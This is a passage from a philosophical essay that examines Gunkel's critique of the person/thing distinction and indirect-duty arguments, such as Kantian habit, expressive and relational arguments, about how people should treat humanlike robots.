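2. The division is exclusive, so every being has to be one or the other.
3. Nobody can show that robots are things, and nobody can show that they are persons.
4. So the division is at fault, and we should stop trying to fit robots into it.

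Most of the book defends the third step. According to Shimizu (2025), in *ロボットは人格か、モノか、それ以外か* ("Are robots persons, things or something else?"), Gunkel sorts writers on robots into critics and advocates. Critics think giving robots anything like moral or legal status would be wrong and dangerous. Advocates think robots need some social recognition or protection, and point out that people already treat a robot dog such as AIBO as more than an object. Gunkel makes the same objections to both sides as he does to the properties view, about definitions, evidence and power.

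He then asks whether a robot could be a natural person, that is, a person by birth. He thinks this category is less secure than it looks, even though the obvious answer is no. Infants and people in comas meet the usual definitions only in part, cyborgs combine what is born with what is made, and many cultures draw the boundary more loosely. A robot might instead become an artificial person, as a company does when the law recognises it. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that some jurisdictions already allow an AI to run a limited liability company. In 2017 the European Parliament proposed considering "electronic persons", and more than 250 scientists and other experts opposed the idea. Gunkel finds that this debate too ends in a stalemate. He compares it to the quarrel between rationalists and empiricists before Kant questioned what both sides took for granted.

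A stalemate among philosophers doesn't show that a question is badly posed, since they have been arguing about free will for centuries. The division into critics and advocates also leaves out defenders of indirect duties, who can agree with the critics that robots lack moral status and with the advocates that robots should be protected. So at least this part of the dispute is not a stalemate.

### Persons, things and actions

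Gunkel is right that the line between persons and things has a history. Aristotle called a slave a living tool. The second-century Roman jurist Gaius said that all law concerns persons, things or actions (meaning lawsuits). Deibel (2021), in *Back to (for) the Future*, quotes the same division from the emperor Justinian's sixth-century legal textbook, through which it later influenced French and German law.

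The Latin *persona* first meant an actor's mask and later a social role. Christian theologians used the word for the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit, and in the early sixth century the philosopher Boethius defined a person as an individual substance of a rational nature. In the seventeenth century, John Locke took a person to be a thinking being that has reason and can reflect on itself. By the time Kant contrasted persons with things, the word had come to mean a being with dignity.

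But this history gives less support to the claim that nothing can be both a person and a thing, which owes more to Kant than to Rome. Gaius was sorting legal rules, and the same being could come under more than one heading. He began the law of persons by dividing all human beings into free people and slaves, and later listed slaves as property, along with oxen and mules. As Deibel explains, Roman law treated slaves as both persons and things, and the Romans never denied that slaves were human.

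### Should robots be slaves?

Roman slaves counted as both persons and things, so some writers have used them as a model for robots. A slave could run a shop with a fund that his master let him manage, and make agreements with customers. If he harmed someone, Deibel says, he was responsible for it, but nobody could sue him until his master freed him, and in the meantime the master was liable. A robot that buys goods or drives a car raises similar questions about who should pay. Deibel finds the Roman reasoning instructive but does not want to revive the Roman remedies, and says the comparison is not a defence of slavery.

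Robots have been associated with slavery since the word "robot" was coined. Gunkel told the Sentience Institute (2022) that the word comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which adapted a Czech word for forced labour. In the play, the robots rise up against their masters.

Gunkel rejects the modern proposals, which he calls "Slavery 2.0". Roman courts could punish a slave who committed a crime, but it is unclear what it would mean to punish a robot. He also thinks the proposals would encourage people to think in terms of masters and slaves again, and would impose one culture's institution on others. Smith (2023), in a review also titled *Person, Thing, Robot*, quotes his warning that the proposals risk "reproducing the injustices and injuries of colonialism".

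A legislature could copy the master's liability without copying the slave's punishment, so the difficulty about punishment is not decisive. But then it wouldn't need the comparison with slaves. Tampere University's *Should robots be electronic persons or slaves?* points out that we can have compulsory insurance, compensation funds and registration numbers for robots without calling them electronic persons. It mentions "e-servants" as an alternative, but we don't need that category either, since cars have insurance and registration numbers without being thought of as servants.

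Some of the proposals don't place robots between persons and things. Bryson, for example, treats robots as things, whatever she calls them. In her blog post *clones should not be slaves*, Bryson (2015) argues that we will own whatever we manufacture, so we should not manufacture anything with the critical traits of a moral subject. Gunkel's complaint about the word "slave" applies to her, but she doesn't propose treating robots as half-persons.

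Another of his targets, Navon's *The Virtuous Servant Owner* (2021), is much closer to the indirect arguments. It discusses "mindless humanoids", robots that look and act like people but have no consciousness. An owner who treats such a robot as a tool may get used to treating people as objects, but one who treats it as a friend may neglect real friends for it. Navon looks for a middle way in the virtue ethics of the medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides. In his legal code, Maimonides allowed a master to work a non-Jewish slave harshly but said that piety and wisdom called for mercy. On this approach, the robot has no moral status, but its owner should treat it well for the sake of his own character and his dealings with people. Navon explicitly builds on Kant's indirect duties.

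The comparison with a merciful master is flawed because Maimonides's slave was a person, and even the kindest master wronged him by owning him, whereas owning a mindless robot wrongs nobody. Anyone who took the merciful master as a model might conclude that owning people is fine as long as one is gentle. This is a good reason to drop the word "servant", but Navon could do that and keep the claim about character.

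Gunkel's own objection is also partly indirect. If talk of robot slaves revives colonial ways of thinking, the victims are people, so he is asking us to think differently about robots because of what our current thinking might do to human beings. He criticised Darling for arguing mainly from human interests. This is consistent if he thinks such reasons are true but incomplete, but he can't dismiss an argument about robots just because it appeals to effects on people.

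### Returning to the Thing

Gunkel rejects all three categories and proposes to return to things in a different sense. He starts from Martin Heidegger's example of a hammer. A carpenter hardly notices her hammer while she is attending to the nail. If the hammer breaks, she stops and examines it. In Gunkel's view, both using the hammer and describing it turn it into an object for somebody. He writes "Thing" with a capital letter for what is not yet anyone's object and so is not defined in contrast to persons. We then decide how to treat a Thing by responding to it, as the relational view says.

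Gunkel finds support in other traditions. Shimizu reports him as saying that the Plains Cree distinguish between animate and inanimate beings without ranking either above the other, and that they regard all beings as kin. In the African tradition of Ubuntu, people become persons through their relations with others rather than being born persons.

These examples are good evidence that Kant's line is not universal, but weaker evidence that we could do without any line. Ubuntu still has a concept of persons, although its account of how someone becomes one is different. And people who regard everything as kin can still treat some kin differently from others, as we do with our cousins and our children.

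It is also unclear what the proposal would mean for the man in the garage. His hammer is as much a Thing as his robot, so if being a Thing were enough to give the robot a claim on him, the hammer would have one too. Gunkel could say that only the robot confronts the man with something like a face. But then the robot's claim would depend on the man's relation to it rather than on its being a Thing, and that may bring back the old line between persons and things. The man relates to his neighbour as someone who can object to what he does, and to his hammer as something to hit nails with, which is already close to treating one as a person and the other as a thing.

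Gunkel describes the book as the start of a journey and an invitation to think differently, so perhaps it's unfair to expect rules from it. But if it is only an invitation, it gives no reason to abandon indirect arguments.

### Does the history discredit the line?

Someone who attacks the line between persons and things could be claiming that it is a product of history, that it is blurred at the edges, or that it marks no moral difference. Gunkel has good evidence for the first two claims, but it doesn't follow that the line marks no moral difference.

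Having a history doesn't by itself discredit the line between persons and things, any more than it discredits the presumption of innocence. A belief's history discredits it when it shows that people would have held the belief whether or not it was true. Slaveholders profited from classing people as property, and would have classed them that way however clearly those people could reason and suffer. That is a reason to distrust where slaveholders drew the line, but not to doubt that people differ morally from things.

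Abolitionists relied on that difference when they complained that the law treated a man like a plough. The complaint makes sense only if a man is not like a plough. Even Justinian's textbook says that slavery is contrary to nature, so the lawyers who maintained it could say that it went against something more basic than law.

Gunkel (2022) describes how the moral community has grown to include foreigners, women, animals and the environment, while machines remain outside. This history should make us careful about whom we exclude, but it doesn't show that machines are next, because people had a separate reason for each change. Women had always been persons, and the men who denied it were wrong, while animals had always been able to suffer. Anyone who wants to include the garage robot needs a reason of that kind too.

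### Companies, dogs, embryos and corpses

The law provides plenty of evidence that the line is blurred. A company is a legal person that can own a warehouse, sign a lease and sue its suppliers, but its shareholders can wind it up without killing anyone.

Under Section 90a of the German Civil Code, added in 1990, animals are not things and special laws protect them. But the rules about things still apply to animals, with the necessary changes, unless another law provides otherwise. A German can therefore buy a dog much as he would buy a bicycle, though special laws limit how he may treat it.

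Courts have disagreed about frozen embryos. In *Davis v. Davis* (1992), a divorcing couple in Tennessee fought over seven of them. The state's supreme court held that, strictly speaking, embryos are neither persons nor property, but belong to an interim category and deserve special respect because of their potential for human life. In 2024 the Supreme Court of Alabama held that frozen embryos count as children under the state's law on the wrongful death of a minor.

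English law has traditionally held that nobody can own a corpse, even though a corpse is not a person. But in 1998 the Court of Appeal upheld a sculptor's conviction for stealing body parts from the Royal College of Surgeons. It said that body parts could become property if someone had used skill to dissect or preserve them.

These cases refute the second step of Gunkel's argument as a description of law, since lawyers have not treated every being as wholly a person or wholly a thing. This makes his conclusion harder to reach. A robot that fitted neither category would show that something was wrong with the division if the division were exclusive. But if legislatures and courts can write special rules for dogs and embryos, they can write some for robots too, without first replacing the distinction between persons and things.

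The cases are also difficult for different reasons. People disagree about embryos because they disagree about what gives a being moral status. Hardly anyone doubts that dogs can suffer, but they are hard to fit into a legal code written mainly for owners and their goods. Companies pose no moral puzzle, because people invented them for convenience. So these cases don't show that the garage robot's moral status is unclear. By stipulation it feels nothing, and it has no potential to become a person.

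Some cases are also clear even if the line is blurred. Midnight is clearly night, although nobody can name the minute when evening ends. Likewise, the man's wife is clearly a person and his hammer clearly isn't. Gunkel's examples of infants and people in comas show that some definitions of "person" are bad. If a definition requires self-consciousness and so excludes newborn babies, we should doubt the definition before we doubt that the babies matter.

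Dogs are the most serious case for Kantians. They aren't persons in Kant's sense, but if Korsgaard is right that we owe them direct duties, they aren't mere things either. In that case, Kant's division of everything into persons or things is false in ethics as well as in law. This wouldn't affect Flattery's habit argument, because anyone who bases moral status on sentience already accepts that some beings matter for their own sake without being rational.

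### Are legal and moral personhood the same question?

Gunkel distinguishes law from morality, though one might object that his argument mixes them, as the examples above do. Shimizu explains that the book separates metaphysical, moral and legal senses of "person". The first two depend on what a being is like, whereas legal personhood depends on recognition by a legal system. Gunkel and Wales (2021), a debate between Gunkel and the theologian Jordan Wales, adds a social sense.

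Gunkel is less careful in his article for the MIT Press, where he writes that the question of a robot's "moral and legal status" comes down to whether a computer can be a legally recognised person or is only a tool or property. But a company is a legally recognised person and has no moral status, and a Roman slave had as much moral status as his master even though he was legally property. So we can't settle a robot's moral status by settling its legal status, or the reverse.

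The book also uses legal developments to show that robot rights already matter. Shimizu reports that one of its examples is a 2020 Pennsylvania law that classifies delivery robots as pedestrians and lets them use the pavement. Legislators can call a machine a pedestrian for the purposes of traffic, just as they can call a ship a person so that people can sue it. It would be strange to conclude that a man who kicks one of these robots has assaulted a pedestrian or wronged the robot.

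So the objection is partly right. Gunkel knows that legal and moral personhood differ, but the variety of legal persons gives him little reason to think that the *moral* line between persons and things is broken. He could reply that legal categories, like the language and habits Coeckelbergh describes, influence whom people notice and care about. But that influence is a reason to write better laws, and we can only tell which laws are better by asking who matters morally.

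### Whom to save from a fire

If the line between persons and things marked no moral difference, indirect arguments would fail completely, because they assume that we can have duties to people. A habit argument makes no sense if hitting one's wife is morally no worse than denting a hammer. The expressive argument also depends on a difference between a person and a likeness of her.

Shimizu offers a case that tests this claim. A man feels closer to the robot in front of him than to a stranger, and wants to save the robot at the cost of the stranger's life. Shimizu suggests that Gunkel might say the man's feeling isn't mistaken, because this is how our moral responses come about. But an account of how the man came to feel this way doesn't establish whom he should save.

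The case is part of Shimizu's broader criticism of Gunkel. Shimizu reads Gunkel as describing how people form moral judgements, but doubts that he can limit himself to description, because to say that a being has moral status is already to say that others must take it into account. To avoid this confusion, Shimizu proposes to separate demands that arise within a particular relationship, and bind only the person in it, from demands that come from moral status and bind everybody. A widow might then feel bound to look after the robot dog her husband left her, although her neighbours owe it nothing.

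This is a sensible way to keep what is attractive in the relational view. But Shimizu also says that the two kinds of demand neither conflict nor outrank one another, and in the fire they do conflict. The man has to save the stranger, because the stranger would lose a life that matters to him, while the robot would lose nothing that matters to it. This difference remains even if "person" and "thing" are poor words for it and we choose others.

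Gunkel has his own reasons to accept the line between persons and things. He objects to slavery and colonialism because people treated other people as property, and this is an objection only if people are not the kind of being one may own. Shimizu also notes that in his lectures on the book he has taken up the charge of dehumanisation. The charge is understandable, because if nothing secure separates persons from things, an employer might conclude that he can treat his workers more like machines, rather than treat his machines better.

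An indirect argument can therefore hold even if much of what Gunkel says about the line is right. The man in the garage owes his wife restraint whether Pennsylvania classes his robot as a pedestrian or the EU one day makes it an electronic person. He would owe it to her even if nobody could say exactly where the line between persons and things falls, because she is clearly a person.

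## Can an indirect argument avoid these objections?

Even if the line between persons and things is clear enough, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel have other objections. Whether an indirect argument avoids them depends on how its defenders state it. Defenders can take the properties view for granted, as Flattery does, leave out every claim about what the robot is, or start from people's relations with robots, as Coeckelbergh himself did in a 2021 article.

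### Taking the properties view for granted

An argument can reasonably start from an assumption its audience shares. A rabbi who tells his congregation not to drive on the Sabbath doesn't have to prove first that God exists. Many people share the assumption behind *Flattery*, since the properties view is the most common view of moral status. *Flattery* suggests that most technology ethicists who like the habit argument are probably not strict Kantians. They don't need to be, because someone who thinks we have direct duties to dogs can accept both of the paper's premises.

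But the rabbi's argument gives his atheist neighbour no reason to leave her car at home. If the habit argument depended on the properties view, Gunkel could likewise reject it without considering evidence about how people behave. That would be a serious weakness in an argument for a law, because a law has to bind people who disagree about moral status.

The habit argument doesn't depend on the properties view, even though Flattery presents it as if it did. The view only explains why anyone would look for an indirect argument. Flattery says that if robots were sentient, many of the people attracted to the argument wouldn't need it. But they could still accept it. Flattery's premises involve moral status only because he defines bad treatment as treatment that would be wrong *if* the robot had moral status. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel could accept this definition, because it leaves open what would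 give the robot that status.

### Leaving out the robot's status

A defender can therefore drop the properties view and lose nothing. The version below is a reconstruction that combines the habit, expressive and self-respect arguments. None of the writers discussed so far puts it in quite this form:

1. We owe it to people, ourselves included, not to weaken our respect for them and not to show them disrespect.
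2. Treating this object in this way weakens our respect for people or shows them disrespect.
3. So we have a reason, which we owe to people, not to treat it in this way.

Whether the object is a robot, a corpse or a flag, nearly all the difficulty in an indirect argument is in the premise about how we treat it. A defender has to support that premise separately for each kind of case. If she says that smashing robots weakens our respect for people, she needs evidence about behaviour, which is still thin. If she says that it shows disrespect, she has to explain what makes it contemptuous. She also has to describe the treatment neutrally, for example as "hitting it with a hammer to enjoy its begging" rather than as "cruelty", which already suggests a victim.

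Coeckelbergh and Gunkel haven't responded to this reconstruction, so we can only infer how well it answers their objections. The complaint that an indirect reason leaves out the robot doesn't refute the reconstructed argument, because its conclusion allows for a further reason that concerns the robot itself.

The argument also does not imply that only people matter. Mamak (2021), in *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human*, reports that Coeckelbergh suggested at a workshop on the rights of animals and AI that the relational approach is human-centred in how we come to know things, but not necessarily in its view of what matters morally. A defender of the reconstruction can similarly say that an argument about people does not have to be part of a morality that is only about people.

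Uncertainty about what goes on inside a robot doesn't affect the argument either, since both premises are about us. They do assume that other people have minds, which a sceptic could also doubt. But Gunkel doesn't conclude from such doubts that we owe people nothing, and anyone who did would face a more serious problem than how to treat robots. The unstable line between persons and things doesn't undermine the argument, because it requires only some clear cases of people. It works the same way whether the object is clearly a thing or hard to classify.

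So the reconstruction avoids all four objections, but it does so by leaving a lot unspecified, including who counts as a person, which robots it covers, and what to do when a robot and a person both need help.

### Who, and what is humanlike?

Kantians disagree about what respect for humanity requires even when no robot is involved. In *Using AI, Using Humanity*, Aylsworth and Castro (2026) reply to Martin Sticker's criticism of how they apply the formula of humanity to the use of large language models. Sticker objects that their conception of "humanity" is ambiguous. He also prefers to ask whether people use *others* merely as means, rather than whether they neglect a duty to develop their own capacities.

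This disagreement hardly matters in the garage example, because the man and his wife are people on any account. It matters more for a robot that resembles a baby. If we owe respect only to beings that can reason, someone who degrades such a robot may fail to respect himself or the baby's parents, but he can't fail to respect babies. A defender of the indirect argument who thinks he does disrespect babies has to explain why we owe them respect. To do that, she needs a theory of moral status for human beings, though not for robots.

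A rule about humanlike robots also needs a criterion for which robots count as humanlike, and Flattery offers only examples. The technical definition of a robot he borrows from an international standards body covers any automated system that senses its surroundings and acts on them to perform tasks. As he notes, this seems to include washing machines. *Humanoid Robots Should Have More Rights than Robodogs* (2025) concludes that humanoid robots should have more protection than other robots because mistreating them could harm people indirectly and sometimes directly.

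Whether that ranking is right depends on which indirect argument supports it. For the habit argument, a robot is humanlike enough if it triggers the reactions that guide how we treat people. A whimpering robot dog might do this better than a humanoid that stands silently in a corner. For the expressive argument, a robot is humanlike enough if no one could reasonably deny that it represents people, and the humanoid usually meets this test better than the dog. Even a silent, motionless wax model of a man's ex-wife would pass it easily. The two arguments therefore need different scales of human likeness. A legislature would have to decide whether it was trying to prevent hardened habits or public displays of contempt before it could say which machines its law covered.

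### Saving a robot or saving a person

Nijssen, Paulus and colleagues asked adults whether they would put one individual at risk to save a group of injured people, according to *Robot saved, people take the hit*, a press release from LMU Munich. The individual was a human, a humanoid robot that the researchers had humanised to some degree, or an obvious machine. Mamak, who finds the results alarming, quotes the researchers' conclusion that people who attribute feelings to a robot become less willing to sacrifice it.

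Mamak asks what four approaches to moral status imply when someone can save either a robot or a human being. On the properties view, the answer depends on what the robot is like. If it has only the intelligence of an insect, we should save the human being. If it is our equal in whatever properties matter, preferring the human being could be discrimination, like preferring the young to the old. If it surpasses us, Mamak thinks we can't rule out that it should take priority.

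The relational approach is the least clear of the four. Mamak thinks it would probably favour human beings, since the relations start with them, but he isn't sure that it would forbid sacrificing a person to save a robot. In environmental ethics, the answer depends on whether human beings or whole ecosystems come first. In 2016 a worker at the Cincinnati Zoo killed a gorilla to protect a three-year-old boy who had fallen into its enclosure, and some environmental ethicists weren't certain he should have.

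Mamak finds the choice of whom to save easiest under indirect duties. On Kant's view, only human beings have moral status, so we should save the human being. But this answer depends on Kant's claim that animals and robots have no status, not on indirect duties. The reconstruction drops that claim to avoid the objections, so it no longer gives this easy answer.

A defender might reply that the argument still implies that it is wrong for a man to carry his robot out of a fire and leave a stranger to burn, because he so clearly fails to respect the stranger. But whether he does depends partly on whether the robot has a comparable claim to his help, which the reconstruction leaves open. If he had saved one stranger and left another, he would not have disrespected the second, because the first had just as good a claim.

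The question of status is easy to answer for the garage robot, because it feels nothing and has no life to lose. A defender of the indirect argument can add this as a separate premise when she needs it. She doesn't need it to criticise a man with a hammer, who could spare both the robot and his wife by putting the hammer down. But she has to answer the question of status whenever robots and people compete, which may be over something as small as the last charged battery in a power cut.

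Mamak also points out that current law puts human life first, and that failing to save someone can be a crime. He suggests that manufacturers might have to mark robots so that drivers with only seconds to react can tell them from people. That would make sense for today's robots, but much less sense if some robots had a claim equal to ours, because the mark would then show drivers only a difference in material.

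### Coeckelbergh's four arguments

In his 2021 article Coeckelbergh tries to fill a gap in his earlier work. The relational view can explain why a child speaks to her teddy bear as if it were a person, but it doesn't establish whether anyone else owes the bear anything. He compares the bear, which the child must imagine as a companion, with "Teddy Bear 2.0", an interactive robot that helps to create that illusion. He then asks whether we should treat such a robot as a "Kantian dog", his term for a being that people believe has no moral status of its own, or whose status they know nothing about.

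He gives four conditions. Meeting any one of them is enough to give a robot what he calls indirect moral standing, and he allows that there may be others:

1. *Character*: other people would see someone who did something bad to the robot as a bad person, or as likely to do bad things to human beings.
2. *Attachment*: a user has grown attached to the robot and feels empathy for it.
3. *Collaboration*: the robot is somebody's partner in play or work, and it is desirable or necessary for the activity to continue.
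4. *Doubt*: users seriously doubt whether the robot lacks moral status.

The conditions reflect four ways he thinks people relate to robots: as social, feeling, playing and doubting beings. His term for the result is confusing, because these reasons are meant to come entirely from the people involved. If the conditions work as he intends, they show that we have indirect duties.

Coeckelbergh's argument from character starts with Kant's man and dog. He adds that whether someone is virtuous depends on how others judge him as well as on how he judges himself. For example, if a man tortured an octopus, we might not trust him to sit in the same room as our child, even if we were unsure whether the octopus had feelings. The condition concerns what others *would* think, so the man in the garage meets it even though he acts in secret. But others can think badly of someone for no good reason. If a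 village shunned a woman because she took old robots apart for their batteries, that would show something about the village, and she would have no duty to stop. The condition should therefore be that others would reasonably think badly of the person, and a defender then has to say what makes that judgement reasonable.

Attachment and collaboration are easier to accept as reasons. If a care robot comforts a patient, I should not hit it, because I ought to respect her feelings. Coeckelbergh compares a robot that someone needs for work to a blind person's guide dog. But these reasons also apply to simple objects, since snapping a blind man's white cane wrongs him and burning a child's favourite blanket wrongs the child. Coeckelbergh accepts that his arguments can cover ordinary teddy bears, and says that robots may meet the conditions to a higher degree. Neither condition gives a reason to spare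 the garage robot, which nobody loves or needs.

The condition about doubt doesn't seem to be indirect at all. Coeckelbergh imagines an owner in Kant's day who accepts the common belief that dogs have no direct moral standing, but begins to question it after living with his own dog. The owner should be cautious, since being wrong would be morally serious. Coeckelbergh calls this an indirect reason because it starts with the owner's doubt. But a mistake would mainly harm the dog, and that harm would be morally serious only if the dog mattered for its own sake. The owner's reason is therefore direct, though he isn't sure he has it.

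If doubt were enough by itself, a man who sincerely wondered whether his kettle minded being boiled would have to stop boiling it. Coeckelbergh anticipates this kind of objection and replies that others can question the man's assessment, and that wide agreement would give us stronger reasons than one person's doubts. But a whole town could agree that kettles mind being boiled and still be wrong. The doubt would be worth acting on only if there were some evidence about the kettle, and then the argument depends on uncertainty about properties again. Coeckelbergh's example of an online conversation is better. If we can't tell whether we are dealing with a human being or a machine, he says, we shouldn't press a button that would destroy whatever is at the other end. That is good advice, but mainly because there might be a person at the other end.

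### Does he answer his own objection?

In 2010 Coeckelbergh wanted both the motive and the justification for moral consideration to come at least partly from the being that receives it. In 2021 he derived the justification from people's relations and experiences. He can partly defend this change, because his earlier objection was to justifications that lie in us *alone*, and in 2021 he presented the indirect reasons as additional ones that do not cancel any direct reasons we may have.

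But he also says that he doesn't see how robots could have direct moral standing, and that anyone who thinks they do has the burden of showing it. If they have none, people's interests are the only justification left in the case of robots, and his 2010 objection applies to his own argument.

Levinas's approach satisfies Coeckelbergh's demand about motives, but not his demand about justification. On Coeckelbergh's reading, our consideration can be directed *towards* the other even though it is based on our experience of the encounter. A woman who comforts a whimpering robot attends to the robot and not to her own character. Kant could have said the same about a woman feeding a dog. Coeckelbergh also suspects that Levinas relies on direct moral standing in the end, because the other's otherness works like a property that gives it a claim, but he sets that side of Levinas aside for his purposes.

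Coeckelbergh uses the American philosopher John Dewey to answer the worry that his approach makes morality a matter of feeling or agreement. For Dewey, moral theories are tools for solving shared problems, and we learn from experience which ones work. Coeckelbergh's example is that people have learned to respect at least some animals more than they used to. He also borrows the idea of moral imagination, which lets us care about beings we never meet. We can ask whether we could *imagine* having a relationship with a distant octopus, as well as whether we have one.

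This makes the approach too broad. Most people can imagine growing fond of almost anything, including a hammer. To exclude the hammer, Coeckelbergh would have to say which imagined relationships are appropriate, and the natural answer is that fondness is more appropriate towards something that can benefit from it.

Coeckelbergh then applies the four conditions to human beings. Suppose propaganda has convinced a woman that members of some group are not really human, and she begins to doubt this when she meets one of them. He thinks her doubt should protect that person, even if no direct argument can persuade her. He believes we should always treat human beings well because they are human, but he thinks this justification may fail in practice when people need it most.

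As advice about how to save lives under a murderous government, this is hard to fault, since a guard's doubts may lead him to spare a prisoner. But he owes it to the prisoner to spare him whether or not he has doubts. The indirect reasons also presuppose that somebody's feelings and interests count from the start. The woman's attachment to her neighbour gives others a reason to spare him only if she matters herself. Coeckelbergh sees this problem and suggests that we could treat people's moral standing as a working view based on shared experience, not as an absolute truth. Like the reconstruction, his suggestion starts with people and still needs an account of why they matter.

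Coeckelbergh's approach is also at least as human-centred as Darling's, which Gunkel criticised. In *Quipping Equipment*, von Xylander finds the same concern in an earlier paper of his about how language makes robots seem like others. On her reading, he wants us to treat robots as quasi-persons for the sake of the people who live with them, not for the robots' own sake.

### People on the receiving end of their own acts

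Coeckelbergh looks for people who might be worse off because of how we treat robots. Friedman (2020), in *Human-robot moral relations*, points out that the person treating the robot that way is always one of the people who might be affected. She calls someone on the receiving end of a morally significant act a "moral patient". People can be moral patients when somebody acts on them through a robot, or when a robot does something to them, but she is mainly interested in people as the patients of their own acts towards robots. She regards the robot itself as only a *perceived* moral patient, but argues that because people perceive robots as conscious, they may morally harm themselves by treating robots immorally.

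This fits the reconstruction well because it identifies somebody the man in the garage may wrong, without any claim about what the robot is. It also explains why the act can seem to have a victim when the robot feels nothing. But the claim that he *may* be harmed could be a prediction about his character, which has the limits of the habit argument, or a claim that the act demeans him, which has the limits of the self-respect argument.

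Possible harm to oneself is also a weak basis for a law. Most legal systems let adults do things that are bad for their character, such as gambling or watching cruel television. *Granting negative rights to humanoid robots* therefore argues that giving these robots rights against interference, such as freedom from violence or discrimination, would prevent the moral degradation of human society as a whole.

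The reconstruction can support a rule against violence if the evidence is found, but it gives less support to a rule against discrimination. A café that bans all robots because they block the aisles disrespects nobody, but one that bans only robots made to look like a despised minority insults members of that minority. The indirect argument can condemn the second ban without giving robots a general right to be served.

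In *‘From Now On, I Choose How to Act’*, Mosti also starts with the person, but she concludes that people who use chatbots are in a practical relationship with them, even though chatbots are not moral agents and cannot reciprocate. She contrasts her approach with two others. Van der Rijt and colleagues take a second-personal approach, on which a relationship requires two parties who can hold each other to account, so there is none with a chatbot. Others take a third-personal approach, asking from the outside whether the chatbot is an agent, and deny that there is a relationship if it isn't.

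Mosti offers a first-personal alternative. Following Korsgaard and other interpreters of Kant, she starts from our ability to reflect on our own actions, which gives us a kind of authority over ourselves. A chatbot can guide what we do, and she thinks this is enough for us to have a practical relationship with it. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot every evening how she should spend the next day. It has no authority over her, but she still has to decide what part its answers will play in her life. On Mosti's account, whether a way of relating to a chatbot is better or worse depends on how people understand themselves as agents.

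If this is right, people can have Kantian reasons to care about their relations with machines without owing the machines anything. But an alarm clock also orients what we do. Mosti could accept that we have a practical relationship with alarm clocks, but then "relationship" means less than it seemed to. Or she could say that chatbots differ from clocks because they offer what look like reasons in conversation.

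Mosti writes about chatbots and does not discuss violence, but the same thought applies to the man in the garage. The robot's pleading can't oblige him to stop, but he has to decide how to take it. If he takes it as entertainment, he is answerable to himself for that. This argument is close to the self-respect argument and has the same limit, because it depends on what the pleading means to him.

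### If meaning is constructed, is moral status constructed too?

The expressive argument requires that acts towards robots have shared meanings, which people create through their practices. A defender who accepts this may seem to concede Coeckelbergh's claim that moral status is constructed.

One way to avoid the concession would be to find a link between robots and people that doesn't depend on convention. Wales (2020) suggests one in *Empathy and Instrumentalization*. He expects social robots to learn their behaviour from the emails, text messages, books and bodily movements of real people. He thinks a robot is a sign of these unknown people, and that our empathy for the robot should lead us to them. This would connect even Erica, who copies no particular woman, with actual human beings.

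But this connection alone doesn't make beating Erica an insult to them. A student who tears up a dictionary in a rage doesn't insult the novelists it quotes, even though the book couldn't exist without their work. Whether an act shows contempt for the people behind an object depends on what such acts mean. So a defender of the expressive argument should accept that this meaning is constructed.

She can accept this and still deny that moral status is constructed. In some countries it is rude to show a guest the soles of your shoes, while in others nobody would notice. People made this convention and could abandon it. But a host who knows the convention and puts his feet up to humiliate his guest wrongs her. The convention explains how he failed to show her respect, but not why he owed it to her. So the example doesn't show that moral status is constructed in any of the three senses, and certainly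 not that it exists only within social practices.

Nyholm makes the same point about robots by distinguishing between having a morally relevant property and representing it. A robot can represent a woman in pain by convention, much as a chess piece can represent a queen, but whether the robot is in pain doesn't depend on convention.

Gunkel might answer that practices also determine who counts as a guest, or as a person owed respect. The expressive argument doesn't refute him, because it starts from the premise that we owe people respect and includes no explanation of why. Someone who thinks that practices create moral status can still use the argument, but will have trouble with a society that despises some of its members. If its practices gave those people a lower status, then mocking them with a grovelling robot wouldn't deny them any status they had. Most defenders of the expressive argument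 would want to say that the mockery insults them even more, but they can say so only if those people are owed more respect than their society gives them.

The concession about meaning has a drawback, because our duties regarding robots may change if smashing them comes to mean something else. In *Artefacts of Change*, Friedman (2025) argues that humanoid robots may alter the norms of our relations with technology, with one another and with ourselves, and that we should anticipate these changes before the technology becomes entrenched.
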